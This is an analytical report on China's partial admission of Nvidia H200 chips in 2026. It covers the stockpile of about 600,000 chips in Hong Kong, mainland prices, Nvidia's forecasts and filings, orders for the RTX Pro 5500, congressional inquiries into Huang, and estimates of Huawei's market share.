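In July 2026, with Huawei unable to meet Chinese demand, officials partly relaxed the block they had placed on the H200 in January. They told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and other companies that they could apply to buy some of the chips. By November, the companies had received only a small part of what they wanted, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong.

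### What officials offered in July

The Information reported the change on 8 July. Each company had to tell officials how many chips it needed and why, according to The Straits Times. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) notes that companies also had to explain why they could not use Chinese chips instead. Officials had not settled the total, but it might stay below 200,000, reportedly less than half of what the companies had requested.

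The Information relied on two unnamed people. A separate source told Feng's newspaper, the South China Morning Post, that the government planned to let selected companies, including Alibaba, buy limited numbers. *What China's rumored limited reopening to Nvidia's H200 implies* (Hsiao, 2026) called the plan tentative. Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in the United States, said only that China's position on US chip exports had been consistent.

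On paper, the July offer was smaller than the January approvals for more than 400,000 chips, which had produced no known deliveries.

The Straits Times reports that a single data centre can use more than 400,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. If those were B200s, 200,000 H200s would have about 22 percent of their computing power. But the H200s would still match the computing power of roughly 400,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950PRs, more than half the number Huawei planned to ship in 2026.

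A shortage of computing power seems to have been the main reason for the change. Shi Shenchang, a Shanghai lawyer who specialises in export controls, told Feng that domestic chips were unlikely to fill the gap in the near term. The Jerusalem Post's *Nvidia was "stuck" with half a million chips*, which summarises a Financial Times report from August, says officials were worried about holding back Chinese AI developers. The Chinese laboratory Moonshot had recently presented K3, a model that came very close to the leading American ones, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai had followed with models of similar ability. Officials may have feared that Chinese companies could not keep up this pace without better training chips.

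### H200s for training, Chinese chips for inference

In July, The Information reported that officials wanted companies to use the H200s for training and prioritize Chinese processors for inference, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story on AsiaOne.

The chips' specifications alone don't explain this division. On paper, the H200's biggest lead over the 950PR is in memory bandwidth, which matters most for one part of inference.

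Software and reliability are better explanations. A large training run uses thousands of chips together for weeks, and a fault in a few of them can interrupt the whole run. A company serving a finished model can spread users across many smaller groups of chips, so a fault affects fewer users. Huawei's software has caused the most trouble in large clusters. *China's Nvidia H200 pivot reveals why CUDA still rules AI* (Li, 2026) treats the July change as a sign of how strong Nvidia's software remains.

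The division also took little business from Huawei, because officials were asking companies to keep buying Chinese chips for inference, the 950PR's main purpose. Companies would mostly use the H200s for work that Huawei had little chance of winning in 2026. The analysts Feng quotes called the plan a "middle-ground solution" that would temporarily ease the training bottleneck and give domestic chipmakers time to improve.

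A rule about how companies use the chips would be hard to enforce. A company can switch an H200 from training a model to answering users' questions on the same day, and no report describes how officials would check. Limiting the number of chips makes this less of a problem, because a company with few H200s and no other good chips for training has a strong reason to save them for that work.

### The first deliveries

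On 14 July, Jeffrey Kessler of the Bureau of Industry and Security told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the quantity of H200 chips shipped to mainland China and Hong Kong under US licences was "trivial", according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). These were the first deliveries since the United States had approved the sales.

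On 18 August the Financial Times reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s in recent weeks. It cited two people with knowledge of the matter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). A few other Chinese technology companies expected similar shipments soon. Tencent was not among the three companies named in early reports of the July plan, so the offer evidently extended beyond those three.

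In mid-August, Nvidia partners, including the server maker Lenovo, told Chinese customers that they could order H200 products again. Customers still needed approval for each purchase from the National Development and Reform Commission, The Jerusalem Post reports. At the end of August, Nvidia still forecast no data-centre revenue from China (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*).

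By early November, several major Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each, one person told Reuters. Reuters did not name the companies or give a total. Even if all ten companies known to have US approval had received 10,000 each, the total would have been 100,000, about half of the ceiling reported in July.

For ByteDance, 10,000 chips were less than a twentieth of what it had reportedly been ready to order in January.

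### Why most of the chips had to stay in Hong Kong

Each company's US licence allowed it to buy up to 100,000 H200s, according to the Financial Times. Reuters had put the limit at 75,000 in May. The United States may have raised it since then, or the two outlets' sources may have disagreed. Chinese officials wanted the companies to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland, to support domestic chipmakers. A company with 10,000 chips on the mainland had brought in a tenth of its US limit.

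Regulators told the companies they could send the other chips to Hong Kong and use them there. US export rules count Hong Kong as part of China, as Morrison Foerster notes, and the companies' US licences covered use of the chips there. But Hong Kong lies outside the mainland's customs border, so chips can arrive there without entering the mainland market.

Companies could now use H200s without disobeying either government, which the two sets of instructions had made impossible in the spring.

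Engineers on the mainland could in principle use chips in Hong Kong to train a model remotely. But Hong Kong had too few data centres suitable for housing the chips, and a shortage of electricity made it hard to quickly build more, according to The Jerusalem Post.

Nvidia rates the H200 at up to 700 watts, so if a company kept 90,000 of its 100,000 chips in Hong Kong, they could draw about 63 megawatts. Ten such companies could need about 630 megawatts. The other processors in the servers, the network equipment and the cooling would add to that.

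The permission to use Hong Kong therefore gave the companies much less computing power than their licences suggested. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* says in its headline that the city "can't power them". Chinese officials may have seen the shortage of electricity as an advantage, because it limited how many H200s could compete with domestic chips. Or they may simply have wanted a compromise and left the companies to deal with the practical difficulties.

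### The 600,000 chips

Reuters reported on 6 November, citing two people familiar with the matter, that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland. China had still not approved large-volume imports. Nvidia, the Hong Kong government, the two Chinese ministries responsible and the four largest known customers did not respond to requests for comment.

If Kessler's account was correct, nearly all of this stock must have arrived after mid-July. In August, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia was holding about 500,000 H200s built largely for Chinese customers. Many of the chips in Hong Kong probably came from that inventory, which Nvidia or its partners had moved closer to the buyers after the first approvals.

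Nvidia probably still owned most of the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong in late October. Its accounts show $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales to China in the quarter to 25 October, which would amount to about 89,000 H200s at $27,000 each, the price reported in December 2025. Those sales could account for all the known deliveries to the mainland, but only a small part of the Hong Kong stock.

At $27,000 each, the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would be worth $16.2 billion. A figure of $5.4 billion also circulates because of an arithmetic error in *$5.4 Billion In Nvidia (NASDAQ* (Prior, 2026). The article multiplies $27,000 by an estimated Chinese demand of 2 million chips and gets $5.4 billion instead of $54 billion. Its headline then applies the wrong figure to the chips in Hong Kong.

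Someone may already have paid the 25 percent US import tariff on the stockpile. The tariff would be about $4 billion at a declared value of $27,000 per chip, or $1.5 billion at $10,000, and the US government would keep the money even if China never let the chips in.

The stockpile had about two-thirds as much processing power as all the AI chips Epoch AI expected Huawei to make in 2026. Meanwhile, Chinese companies were paying very high prices for the few H200s they could find on the mainland.

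### What H200s cost on the mainland

By the end of October, a seller on the mainland was offering a server with eight H200s for more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000), one person told Reuters. That was about three times the price a year earlier. The table compares this offer with other prices. The October 2025 figure is calculated from the reported tripling, and the December 2025 module price comes from the Reuters report on that month's orders.

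| Date | Product | Price (yuan) | Price per H200 (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Server with eight H200s, unofficial market | About 2 million | About 250,000 |
| December 2025 | Module of eight H200s, expected price from Nvidia | About 1.5 million | About 187,500 |
| October 2026 | Single H200 card, university purchase | 437,350 | 437,350 |
| October 2026 | Server with eight H200s, unofficial market | Over 6 million | Over 750,000 |
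| October 2026 | Server with Blackwell chips, unofficial market | Over 20 million | Not applicable |

A server costs more than a module because it includes other processors, memory and network equipment. Memory became much more expensive during 2026, which explains part of the increase in the server's price, but probably not most of the extra 4 million yuan.

Northwestern Polytechnical University named a supplier for two H200 cards on 21 October, at 437,350 yuan each, according to a procurement record reported in EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment*. That is about two and a third times the module price per chip from December, though the comparison is inexact because these cards are a version of the H200 that plugs into an ordinary server. The record does not show where the cards came from or whether the university received them. They are unlikely to have been exported under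 a US licence, because the university is on the US Entity List.

Both prices suggest that many companies wanted H200s and could not get them through official channels. In October 2025 the United States still barred sales of the chip to China, so every H200 on the mainland was contraband or close to it. A year later the price had tripled, even though the United States had licensed ten companies to buy the chip and hundreds of thousands were stockpiled in Hong Kong, so the US restriction was no longer the cause of the shortage.

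The server was also expensive compared with Huawei's cards. Each H200 in it cost 750,000 yuan, and a customer could have ordered nearly three cards with Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT chip for that amount at the September price. Three of those cards would have about one and a half times the H200's computing power and two and a half times its memory bandwidth. Anyone who paid the H200 price must have strongly valued Nvidia's software or having the chip immediately.

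These figures don't show how many more H200s Chinese companies would have bought. EconoTimes notes that the 6 million yuan was a quote, with no confirmed sale. In a market this small, a few desperate buyers can push up the price even if most companies refuse to pay it. Orders are a better guide to the scale of demand. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with US export rules. The cards had a combined list price of more than $35 billion.

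Reuters' sources said some buyers also obtained small shipments of H200s through intermediaries. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) uses customs statistics to infer a much larger indirect trade in restricted Nvidia chips.

### The stock at the beginning of December

According to the latest reports, from mid-November, the chips were still in Hong Kong. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China, and AsiaOne said this raised doubts about the future of the licensing arrangement. The chips already in Hong Kong still needed either Chinese import approval or a local data centre with enough power to run them.

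It is unclear whether Trump and Xi discussed the stockpile in their autumn talks. Chinese officials could release it without a formal agreement with Washington, because the National Development and Reform Commission was already approving individual purchases.

The US rule of 19 November on remote access may have made the H200s in Hong Kong more valuable to Chinese companies. If the rule stops these companies from using restricted Nvidia chips in third countries, as the Bureau of Industry and Security intends, they will have a stronger reason to press Chinese officials to release the stockpile.

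Nvidia could instead try to sell the stock elsewhere, but the same rule made that harder by adding licence requirements for four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil. American customers could still buy H200s, but they also had access to the newer Blackwell chips.

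## How Nvidia responded

Nvidia expected to be selling H200s in China by February 2026. It sold very few until the summer, and in November it said it had stopped selling them, with about 600,000 in Hong Kong. In the meantime, it left China out of its sales forecasts and absorbed the American tariff. By October, Chinese companies were trying to buy millions of a weaker Nvidia graphics card instead.

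### The plan for February

By mid-January, Nvidia had told Chinese customers that it aimed to deliver the first H200s before the Lunar New Year in mid-February, according to American Bazaar, which summarises Reuters reporting. It would fill the first orders from existing stock, with 5,000 to 10,000 eight-chip modules, or 40,000 to 80,000 H200s. At $27,000 per chip, these chips would have brought in $1.1 billion to $2.2 billion. Nvidia also planned to add production capacity and take orders for it from the second quarter.

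Nvidia planned a cautious start with a small first delivery, even though it reportedly had 700,000 H200s in stock and orders for more than 2 million. Neither the US nor China had cleared the sales when Nvidia made the plan, so starting small limited its potential losses.

It is less clear how much of the risk Nvidia's customers carried. Nvidia denied taking payment for undelivered orders, but there were reports of non-refundable orders. These could both be true if Chinese server makers owed the money to a distributor, or if the no-refund terms applied only after delivery. Nvidia's accounts show that it bore at least part of the cost when the sales did not happen.

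Nvidia had sold no H200s to China by the February date. It first reached the sales volume planned for that initial delivery in the quarter that ended on 25 October, when its licensed sales to China were equivalent to about 89,000 chips.

Huang said on 17 March that Nvidia was restarting H200 production, so it had apparently also stopped making the chip for a time. The restart may have added few chips for China. Nvidia's licensed sales up to late October came to no more than about 122,000 H200s at $27,000 each. Adding the 600,000 in Hong Kong gives about 720,000, close to Nvidia's reported stock in December 2025. The match could be a coincidence, since Nvidia may have sold some of the old stock elsewhere and replaced it.

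### What the H200 cost Nvidia

Nvidia described the problem most fully in its quarterly report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 August. Nvidia (2026) wrote that the US government had licensed "small amounts" of H200s for particular Chinese customers, but that the sales "were restricted by the PRC government". Nvidia had shipped only a fraction of what its licences allowed.

Nvidia took a $0.4 billion charge on the H200 in the six months to 26 July. Such a charge covers stock that a company no longer expects to sell at a profit and supplies it has promised to buy but no longer needs. Nvidia said the charge arose because demand for the H200 had "diminished". The chip's unofficial price in China roughly tripled in a year, so that explanation is odd unless "demand" means orders that Nvidia could fill.

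Nvidia had taken a far larger charge, $4.5 billion, on the H20 in the spring of 2025, after the United States required a licence to sell it. Nvidia had designed the H20 for China and had few other buyers for it, whereas companies in many countries use the H200. The smaller charge on the H200 suggests that Nvidia still expected to sell most of those chips, since $0.4 billion spread over the 500,000 it reportedly held in August would be only $800 each.

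Nvidia also said in the filing that it had been unable to pass any of the 25 percent US tariff on to customers and did not expect to do so in future. If an H200 sold for $27,000 and earned Nvidia's average gross margin of 75 percent before the tariff, it would cost about $6,750 to make. A tariff on the full price would add another $6,750 in costs and cut the margin to 50 percent. Nvidia would still make $13,500 on each chip before other expenses, so the tariff alone gave it little reason to leave the market.

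Nvidia could not raise its price, which is surprising because some buyers were paying more unofficially. It may have agreed on prices before the United States introduced the tariff. The few customers with Chinese approval may also have been able to bargain, because Nvidia could not sell the chips to anyone else in mainland China.

### Forecasts without China

Nvidia had started leaving uncertain Chinese sales out of its next-quarter revenue forecasts before it could sell the H200 in China. In August 2025 it excluded the H20, although it estimated that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth if "geopolitical" issues were resolved, Fortune (2025) reported. In November 2025 Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said that sizeable orders from China had never materialised.

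Even with the H200, Nvidia still assumed no revenue from data-centre computing products in China in its May 2026 forecast. It made the same assumption in August and November, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The table compares these forecasts with the results.

| Forecast published | Quarter ending | Revenue forecast | Actual revenue | Licensed Hopper sales to China |
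|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 26 July 2026 | $91.0 billion | $96.2 billion | Under $0.9 billion |
| August 2026 | 25 October 2026 | $108.0 billion | $115.8 billion | $2.4 billion |
| November 2026 | 31 January 2027 | $130.0 billion | Not yet known | None in forecast |

For the July quarter, Nvidia disclosed only that Hopper shipments to China made up less than 1 percent of its $89.0 billion in data-centre revenue. At $27,000 each, that would be fewer than 33,000 H200s.

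In May, Nvidia left China out of its revenue forecast, even though Huang had said two months earlier that the company had Chinese orders and clearance from both governments. Nvidia evidently did not consider those orders firm enough to count on. The forecast was a better guide than Huang's remarks, since no H200 had reached a Chinese customer by mid-May.

However, a forecast of zero did not mean that Nvidia expected to sell nothing. It had also assumed zero in August, then sold $2.4 billion worth, almost a third of the amount by which its revenue beat the forecast. The November forecast was different because Kress, by then also interim chief executive, said that shipments had stopped.

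Nvidia could plan without China because its other customers were buying so much. Its revenue reached a record $68.1 billion in the quarter to 25 January, before it had sold any H200s under the new policy. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the October quarter. Licensed sales to China made up about 2 percent of that. Its commitments to buy supplies and production capacity rose from $119 billion in April to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October, mostly because of the number of newer chips it expected to sell.

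### Huang's claim that Nvidia's share had fallen to nothing

Huang has said that US restrictions reduced Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for AI data-centre chips from a near monopoly to effectively nothing, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Nvidia earned $17.1 billion in China in its 2025 fiscal year.

Nvidia's accounts support the claim for the first half of 2026. It had delivered no H200s to China by mid-May, and the few it delivered by late July earned less than $0.9 billion. The claim fits the following quarter poorly, because Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China between late July and late October. Huawei's forecast of $12 billion in AI chip revenue for the year averages $3 billion a quarter, though Huawei probably sold more than that in those months because it planned to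 ship most of its new chips in the second half.

Market share based on new legal sales also excludes many of the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies use. These companies rent some chips in other countries, obtain others through intermediaries, and still run ones they bought before the restrictions. A company can therefore depend heavily on Nvidia's chips even if Nvidia earns little from it.

Huang's explanation of the fall has become less accurate than his description of it. US rules did shut Nvidia out of most of the market before 2026, and they still keep Blackwell chips out. But in August 2026 Nvidia said Chinese restrictions were the obstacle to selling the H200. From the spring onwards, looser US rules on the H200 would probably have done little to raise Nvidia's share unless China also let in more of the chips.

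### Orders for the RTX Pro 5500

Nvidia designed the RTX Pro 5500 for workstations, the powerful desktop computers that engineers and film studios use. Reuters reported on 20 October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of the cards at about $11,400 each, worth over $35 billion in total. Two of its sources said that orders from all Chinese customers had passed 6 million cards, according to BNN Bloomberg.

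*Milliárdos Nvidia-rendelés Kínából* (2026), from the Hungarian hardware site HardverFokusz.hu, says the card has as many CUDA cores, the small processing units in an Nvidia chip, as Nvidia's top gaming card, the RTX 5090, and 84 GB of memory. The memory is GDDR7, which is common in gaming cards and slower than the stacked memory in the H200.

The companies plan to use the cards mainly for inference, according to *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026). That makes the RTX Pro 5500 a more direct competitor to Huawei's Ascend 950PR than the H200 is, since Chinese officials wanted companies to keep their H200s for training. The RTX Pro 5500 and the 950PR also cost about the same, and both are cheaper than the H200. The table shows how many of each chip a company would need to hold the weights of DeepSeek's V4-Flash, which take up 284 GB at 8 bits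 per weight.

| Chip | Memory (GB) | Chips needed | Approximate cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia RTX Pro 5500 | 84 | 4 | $45,600 |
| Nvidia H200, official price | 141 | 3 | $81,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR, October price | 128 | 3 | $36,000 |

The calculation covers only memory, leaving out the servers, the extra memory that each user's conversation takes up, and how fast the chips would answer. But it shows why a company might choose the RTX Pro 5500 over the H200 for serving a model of this size. The Nvidia cards would cost somewhat more than the 950PR, but the company's engineers already know their software.

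#### How many cards Nvidia can deliver

Nvidia told customers and partners that it could not guarantee it would fill the orders. One of Reuters' sources said partners might receive only 5 to 10 percent of what they had asked for. For the three largest buyers, that would be roughly 150,000 to 300,000 cards, worth $1.7 billion to $3.4 billion. Another source said Nvidia could make no more than 3 million cards for the whole world in 2027, half of what Chinese customers alone had ordered.

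Factory capacity is the main constraint. Stan reports that two of the sources expected Nvidia to give much of its TSMC capacity to Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, starting in 2027. Nvidia has good reason to do so because customers outside China want the new chips and it was already describing some supply constraints in August.

Nvidia told customers to expect samples in December and commercial deliveries from the first quarter of 2027. By early November, Chinese companies expected only tens of thousands of cards by early 2027, about 1 percent of the orders, according to Radar Digital's *Nvidia* (2026).

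The shortage also makes the orders a poor measure of how many cards the companies need. If a supplier fills 10 percent of each order, a company that needs 100,000 cards has to ask for a million. Buyers who expect rationing often inflate their orders for this reason, so the $35 billion figure may overstate what they need. Nvidia's whole Edge Computing business, which includes workstations, earned $8.2 billion in the October quarter. At that rate, it would take more than four quarters to earn $35 billion.

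If Nvidia counts the card as a workstation product, the card's sales may not appear under data-centre revenue. Nvidia could then keep assuming no data-centre computing revenue from China while selling Chinese cloud companies cards for their data centres.

#### Whether China will allow the card in

There are no reports that China has approved imports of the RTX Pro 5500, and its earlier decisions suggest it may not. China had already blocked the similar RTX Pro 6000D and the RTX 5090D V2, although both complied with US rules.

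Chinese companies also showed little interest in the 6000D at the time. According to Stan, they were hoping the United States would allow stronger chips, and that hope has since faded. China's block would have discouraged them too, so their sudden enthusiasm for the RTX Pro 5500 may mean they now expect officials to be more lenient. July's decision to admit some H200s gave them a reason to expect this.

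The companies may also have ordered without any such assurance. Commercial deliveries are not due until 2027, which leaves time to seek approval, and a company that waited for a decision would fall behind its rivals in the queue. Chinese officials face a harder choice than they did with the H200, because large numbers of cheap inference cards would compete for the work they have been reserving for domestic chips. Nvidia's limited production would make approval easier, because a few hundred thousand cards would threaten Huawei much less than 6 million would.

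### The halt in November

Kress announced on an earnings call on 17 November that Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to China. She said Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter, but "we are no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China". She did not say why or when the shipments had stopped, or whether the halt was permanent, AsiaOne reports.

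Harvey Jones, Nvidia's newly appointed first chair, came closest to an explanation. He said the board recognised that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). He could have meant US policy, Chinese policy or both.

Nvidia most likely stopped shipping H200s because of China's import restrictions. Chinese officials had approved only small deliveries, and Nvidia already had hundreds of thousands of unsold chips just outside the mainland, so it had no need to send more. If so, it stopped because the companies with approvals had received their chips and officials had issued no further approvals.

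Nvidia may also have been nearing the export limits in its US licences. The chips in Hong Kong would count towards those limits even if no customer had taken them. Counting both the stockpile and the chips already sold, Nvidia had exported about 600,000 to 720,000 chips, not far below the total of 750,000 implied by the limits that Reuters reported in May. The higher limits that the Financial Times reported later would allow many more exports, which weakens this explanation.

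The new US rule on remote access, which came out the day before the call, may have made Nvidia's lawyers more careful. The scandal over Huang, who had resigned the week before the call, may have had the same effect. Neither event can explain a halt that began earlier, and Kress's statement doesn't rule out that Nvidia's last shipment went out in October or before.

### Who owns the chips in Hong Kong

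Nvidia's licensed sales in the July and October quarters came to at most $3.3 billion, or about 122,000 H200s. Some of those chips had already reached the mainland, but even if all of them had stayed in Hong Kong, customers would own only a fifth of the stockpile there.

A lower price would not explain the gap. Nvidia would have had to charge $4,000 per chip, less than a sixth of the reported price, for 600,000 chips to bring in $2.4 billion. The number sold could easily be below 122,000, because Kress's figure covers all licensed Hopper products and may include other equipment sold with the chips.

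The forecast that Nvidia published on 17 November included no sales of licensed Hopper products up to the end of January. If Nvidia had sold the stockpile between the end of the October quarter and the Reuters report on 6 November, the forecast would have had to include about $13 billion to $16 billion from those sales.

The remaining possibility is that server makers or distributors bought the chips and Nvidia did not count them as sales to China. Nvidia assigns revenue to regions by the location of its direct customer's headquarters and warns that the chips may go somewhere else. However, Kress gave a figure for licensed products sold to China, and that figure should depend on the licence, not the customer's headquarters. Nvidia itself also reportedly held a large stock of the chips in August, which makes this possibility less likely.

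Nvidia therefore probably owns most of the stockpile, although it has not said so.

The US tariff complicates this conclusion, because Nvidia would have had to pay roughly $1.5 billion to $4 billion on chips it had not yet sold. That would have been a large risk to take before China approved the purchases. Nvidia may have thought it worth taking in the late summer, when Chinese officials had begun to let chips in and the profit on selling 600,000 of them would have been about $8 billion, even after a tariff on the full price.

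Nvidia's profit margins suggest that it had not given up on the chips by late October. At $6,750 each, 600,000 H200s would have cost about $4 billion to make. Writing that off would have cut the quarter's gross margin by about 3.5 percentage points, but the margin fell only from 75.0 to 74.8 percent. secwatch.observer reports that Nvidia forecast a margin of 71 to 72 percent for the following quarter. A write-down could contribute to a fall of that size, but so could more expensive components or the cost of launching Rubin.

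### Huang's return and the inquiries in Congress

Huang, who had lobbied for the H200 decision, resigned after reports about his personal conduct, including a relationship with Alice Huang (no relation), a former executive of the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed. US officials suspect her of spying for China. He disputes that she is a Chinese agent. Nvidia reinstated him as chief executive on 23 November.

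The congressional inquiries that followed mostly concern chips that allegedly reached China without a licence, rather than the H200s Nvidia sold with one. Lawmakers want to know whether Megaspeed diverted restricted Nvidia chips to China and what Nvidia knew. An Nvidia spokesperson said the company had blocked sales to Megaspeed in June 2025 on its own initiative, without a formal US warning. Commerce Department investigators had asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed in May, according to Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*.

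Huang denied wrongdoing in a statement for a closed House interview on 1 December. He said he believed Nvidia had complied with all export controls and had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought would divert them to China. He said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted any. He also said he did not believe he had ever given Alice Huang confidential information.

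Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that by the end of the 11-hour interview Huang had admitted under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China. The committee's Republican majority said Huang could not recall or did not know how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, or what checks it had made, Gioino reports. Such an admission would contradict Huang's earlier denials of diversion, but not his statement that Nvidia did not knowingly sell to smugglers.

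Huang testified in public before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, alleged that he had "repeatedly lied to the American people" to justify selling chips to China, and had also lied to investors. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang said he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, and maintained that Nvidia had followed the export rules. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

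The smuggling allegations could make US licences for H200 sales harder to get or keep. Meeks has already linked the two issues, accusing the administration of failing to "carefully vet and reject H200 license applications". Jeffrey Kessler had reportedly pressed his staff to approve those applications faster. If the Commerce Department responds with slower reviews or tougher conditions, Nvidia could lose US permission for further sales just as Chinese companies become more eager to buy.

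Huang's return and testimony had not led to any reported resumption of H200 shipments by early December. Nvidia's forecast still includes none before the end of January, though its October-quarter sales show that it can deliver chips left out of a forecast if Chinese officials approve them.

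## What drove the demand for Huawei's chips

By late 2026 Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to China, and Huawei still could not make enough chips for its Chinese customers. China's block on the H200 is an obvious explanation for the demand for Huawei's chips, but US export controls, better Huawei chips and software, or growth in AI use beyond what all suppliers together could serve may also have contributed.

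Any of these could change who bought from Huawei without changing how many chips it sold. For example, if Huawei can make 100 chips and customers want 150, it sells 100. If the government then shuts out Nvidia and demand rises to 250, Huawei still sells 100, but more customers are left waiting and the price may be higher. Huawei was in roughly this position in 2026, and it would probably have sold nearly every AI chip it could make even if China had admitted the H200.

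### Market shares in 2025 and 2026

Estimates of Huawei's share of the Chinese market in 2026 range from 28 percent to more than half, partly because analysts count different things. The research firm IDC, which counts chips shipped, put the 2025 total at about 4 million, including 2.2 million from Nvidia and 812,000 from Huawei, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026). In the first half of 2026, Nvidia's shipments fell 44 percent from a year earlier to 678,000, while Huawei's rose from more than 300,000 to 572,000, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026).

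The investment research firm Bernstein expected a much steeper fall for Nvidia, to around 8 percent in 2026, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). Deng reported that TrendForce forecast in June that Chinese companies would take 79 percent of the AI server market, including chips internet companies design for themselves. In August, TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) put their share of high-end AI chips at nearly 90 percent. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publisher, expected Huawei alone to take more than half of the Chinese market.

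| Estimate | Period | What it covers | Nvidia | Huawei | All Chinese suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDC | 2025 | Accelerator cards shipped | 55% | 20% | 41% |
| IDC | First half of 2026 | Accelerators shipped | 34% | 28% | At least 47% |
| Bernstein | 2025 | AI chip market | About 40% | About 40% | Not given |
| Bernstein | 2026 forecast | AI chip market | About 8% | About 50% | Not given |
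| TrendForce, June | 2025 | AI server market | 34% for all foreign suppliers | Not given | 66% |
| TrendForce, June | 2026 forecast | AI server market | 21% for all foreign suppliers | Not given | 79% |
| TrendForce, August | 2026 forecast | High-end AI chips | Not given | Not given | Nearly 90% |
| DIGITIMES, April | 2026 forecast | High-end cloud accelerators | Not given | Over 50% | Not given |

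IDC counts a weak chip the same as a powerful one, so its shares are a poor guide to computing power. Its figure of 678,000 Nvidia chips is also puzzling, because Nvidia had delivered no H200s to China by mid-May. IDC did not say which products it counted or whether they included advanced Blackwell chips, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). The total may include weaker cards that need no US licence, or chips that reached China through intermediaries.

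Bernstein's much lower figure for Nvidia could be consistent with IDC's if Bernstein measured revenue or counted only official sales. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports Bernstein's figures alongside the August forecast but does not explain Bernstein's method.

The forecast of nearly 90 percent looks reasonable for official sales by value. Morgan Stanley expected Chinese suppliers to sell about $21 billion of AI chips in 2026, and Nvidia's licensed sales up to late October came to at most $3.3 billion. On those figures, Chinese suppliers would have 86 percent. Tom's Hardware reports that Morgan Stanley expects the same share in 2030, in a market worth about $67 billion. Official sales don't show which chips Chinese companies actually use, because many of those are older Nvidia chips or Nvidia chips rented abroad.

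Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, said around the end of September that Ascend now outsells Nvidia in China, citing Huawei's own data. Huawei acknowledged that figures for Nvidia's share were hard to collect, according to ServerNews. IDC's count contradicts the claim for the first half of the year, when Nvidia shipped 106,000 more chips than Huawei. But Huawei was due to have begun full-scale shipments of the 950PR before Xu spoke, and by then it was probably ahead in official revenue.

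Other Chinese suppliers also grew. Cambricon's 5 percent share in the first half of 2026 comes to about 100,000 chips, almost as many as the 116,000 it shipped in all of 2025. By the same calculation, Alibaba's chip unit T-Head shipped about 140,000, Baidu's Kunlunxin 80,000 and the chip designer Hygon 60,000. Huawei's share of these five companies' combined shipments rose only slightly, from about 58 percent in 2025 to about 60 percent in the first half of 2026.

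### What each explanation predicts

The four explanations imply different dates for the growth in Huawei's orders, and different behaviour from buyers who can get Nvidia chips.

| Explanation | When Huawei's orders should grow | What buyers should do when Nvidia chips become available |
|---|---|---|
| US export controls | After Washington halts H20 sales in April 2025 | Return to Nvidia once Washington licenses the H200 |
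| China's steering | After officials discourage the H20 in August 2025, and again after the January 2026 instruction | Return to Nvidia only when Chinese officials let them |
| Better Huawei chips and software | After customers test the 950PR and DeepSeek releases V4, between January and April 2026 | Keep buying from Huawei |
| Growth in AI use | Throughout, along with orders for other suppliers | Buy from both |

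### US controls

ByteDance's plan to spend 40 billion yuan on Ascend chips supports the first explanation, because the plan predates the January block and TechNode linked it partly to the H20 halt.

Cambricon also benefited early. In August 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the company's revenue had risen 4,300 percent, an increase possible only from a small base. Nvidia had said its revenue forecast for the July quarter would have been $8 billion higher without US restrictions. That is more than Huawei earned from AI chips in all of 2025, so Huawei alone could not have filled the gap left by the H20 halt.

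However, Washington agreed in July 2025 to allow H20 sales again, and Chinese officials then pressed ByteDance to avoid Nvidia's chips, so by December China was partly responsible for ByteDance's shortage. The plan came before the January block, so the block could not have caused it, but earlier Chinese pressure could have.

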